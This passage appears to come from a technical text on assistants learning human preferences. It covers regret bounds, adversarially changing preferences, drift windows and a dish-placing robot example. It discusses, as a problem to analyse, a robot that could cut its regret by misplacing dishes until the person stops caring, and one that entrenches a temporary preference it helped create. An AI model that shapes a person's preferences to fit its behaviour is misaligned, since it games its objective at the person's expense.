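Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed strategies for both players in hindsight would have earned. If those strategies earn 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Total regret against this 63% benchmark over $T$ rounds grows at most like $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the bound on average regret takes about 16 times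 as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the rate improves to √T, and halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. The person also has to follow a particular learning algorithm, which few people would do in an everyday task.

The guarantee holds only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, though the preferences may vary in any way. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has only two signals, and the pair earns 1 whenever the assistant identifies the current preference. In hindsight, some fixed pair of strategies that gave up on the rarest preference would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an adversary who sees the history can always choose a preference that the players get right at most half the time. Their regret is therefore at least a sixth of the number of rounds, or 730 in a year with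 twelve dishes an evening.

A person who gradually gets used to a hook is very different from this adversary. The result shows that no algorithm can handle every way preferences might respond to the assistant, but some may be quite easy.

Influence also raises a problem that better tracking can't solve. Suppose the robot places 60% of the dishes where the person wants them. It could lower its regret by learning more about the person, or by leaving dishes in the wrong place until the person stops caring. If the second approach works, regret is zero under the new θ because every placement is acceptable, but 40% of the dishes are still in the wrong place under the old θ. We can't use regret in hindsight to decide which θ should count, because it compares strategies on the same sequence of preferences, and a different assistant would have led to a different sequence.

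### How long can a preference count as fixed?

The fixed-preference assumption can be useful even when it is false. If the preference drifts by 0.01 an evening, a plain average of the last 27 readings has a typical error of 0.23, slightly better than the best constant step in the table. Averaging only five readings gives an error of 0.45 because of noise, and averaging 100 gives 0.51 because of the drift. At this speed, the robot should therefore treat the preference as fixed over about four weeks and discard older readings. A household gives the robot only a few corrections an evening, so a learner that treated each one as a sign of change would never settle on an estimate.

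A short window does not protect against errors caused by temporary behaviour. Suppose the person sprains a wrist and keeps the heavy pots on the middle shelf for a fortnight. The robot observes 14 consistent evenings and infers that the person prefers the pots there. By the time the wrist has healed, the robot is already putting them on the middle shelf, and the person is busy and leaves them there. The likelihood step counts each evening without a correction as further evidence of that preference. As with the newcomer's hook, an early, temporary experience determines what happens later, but here the robot also helps produce the evidence.

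Constant steps don't fix this, because they discount the years of data from before the sprain faster than the shrinking average does. A better fix is to include the cause in the state. With a feature for "wrist hurts", the same θ can recommend the middle shelf now and the bottom shelf next month. Many apparent changes of preference are probably changes of circumstances like this one. If the robot has no such feature, it can ask, after the second or third unusual correction, whether the new place is permanent. It should also give much less weight to placements the person left alone than to ones they made themselves.
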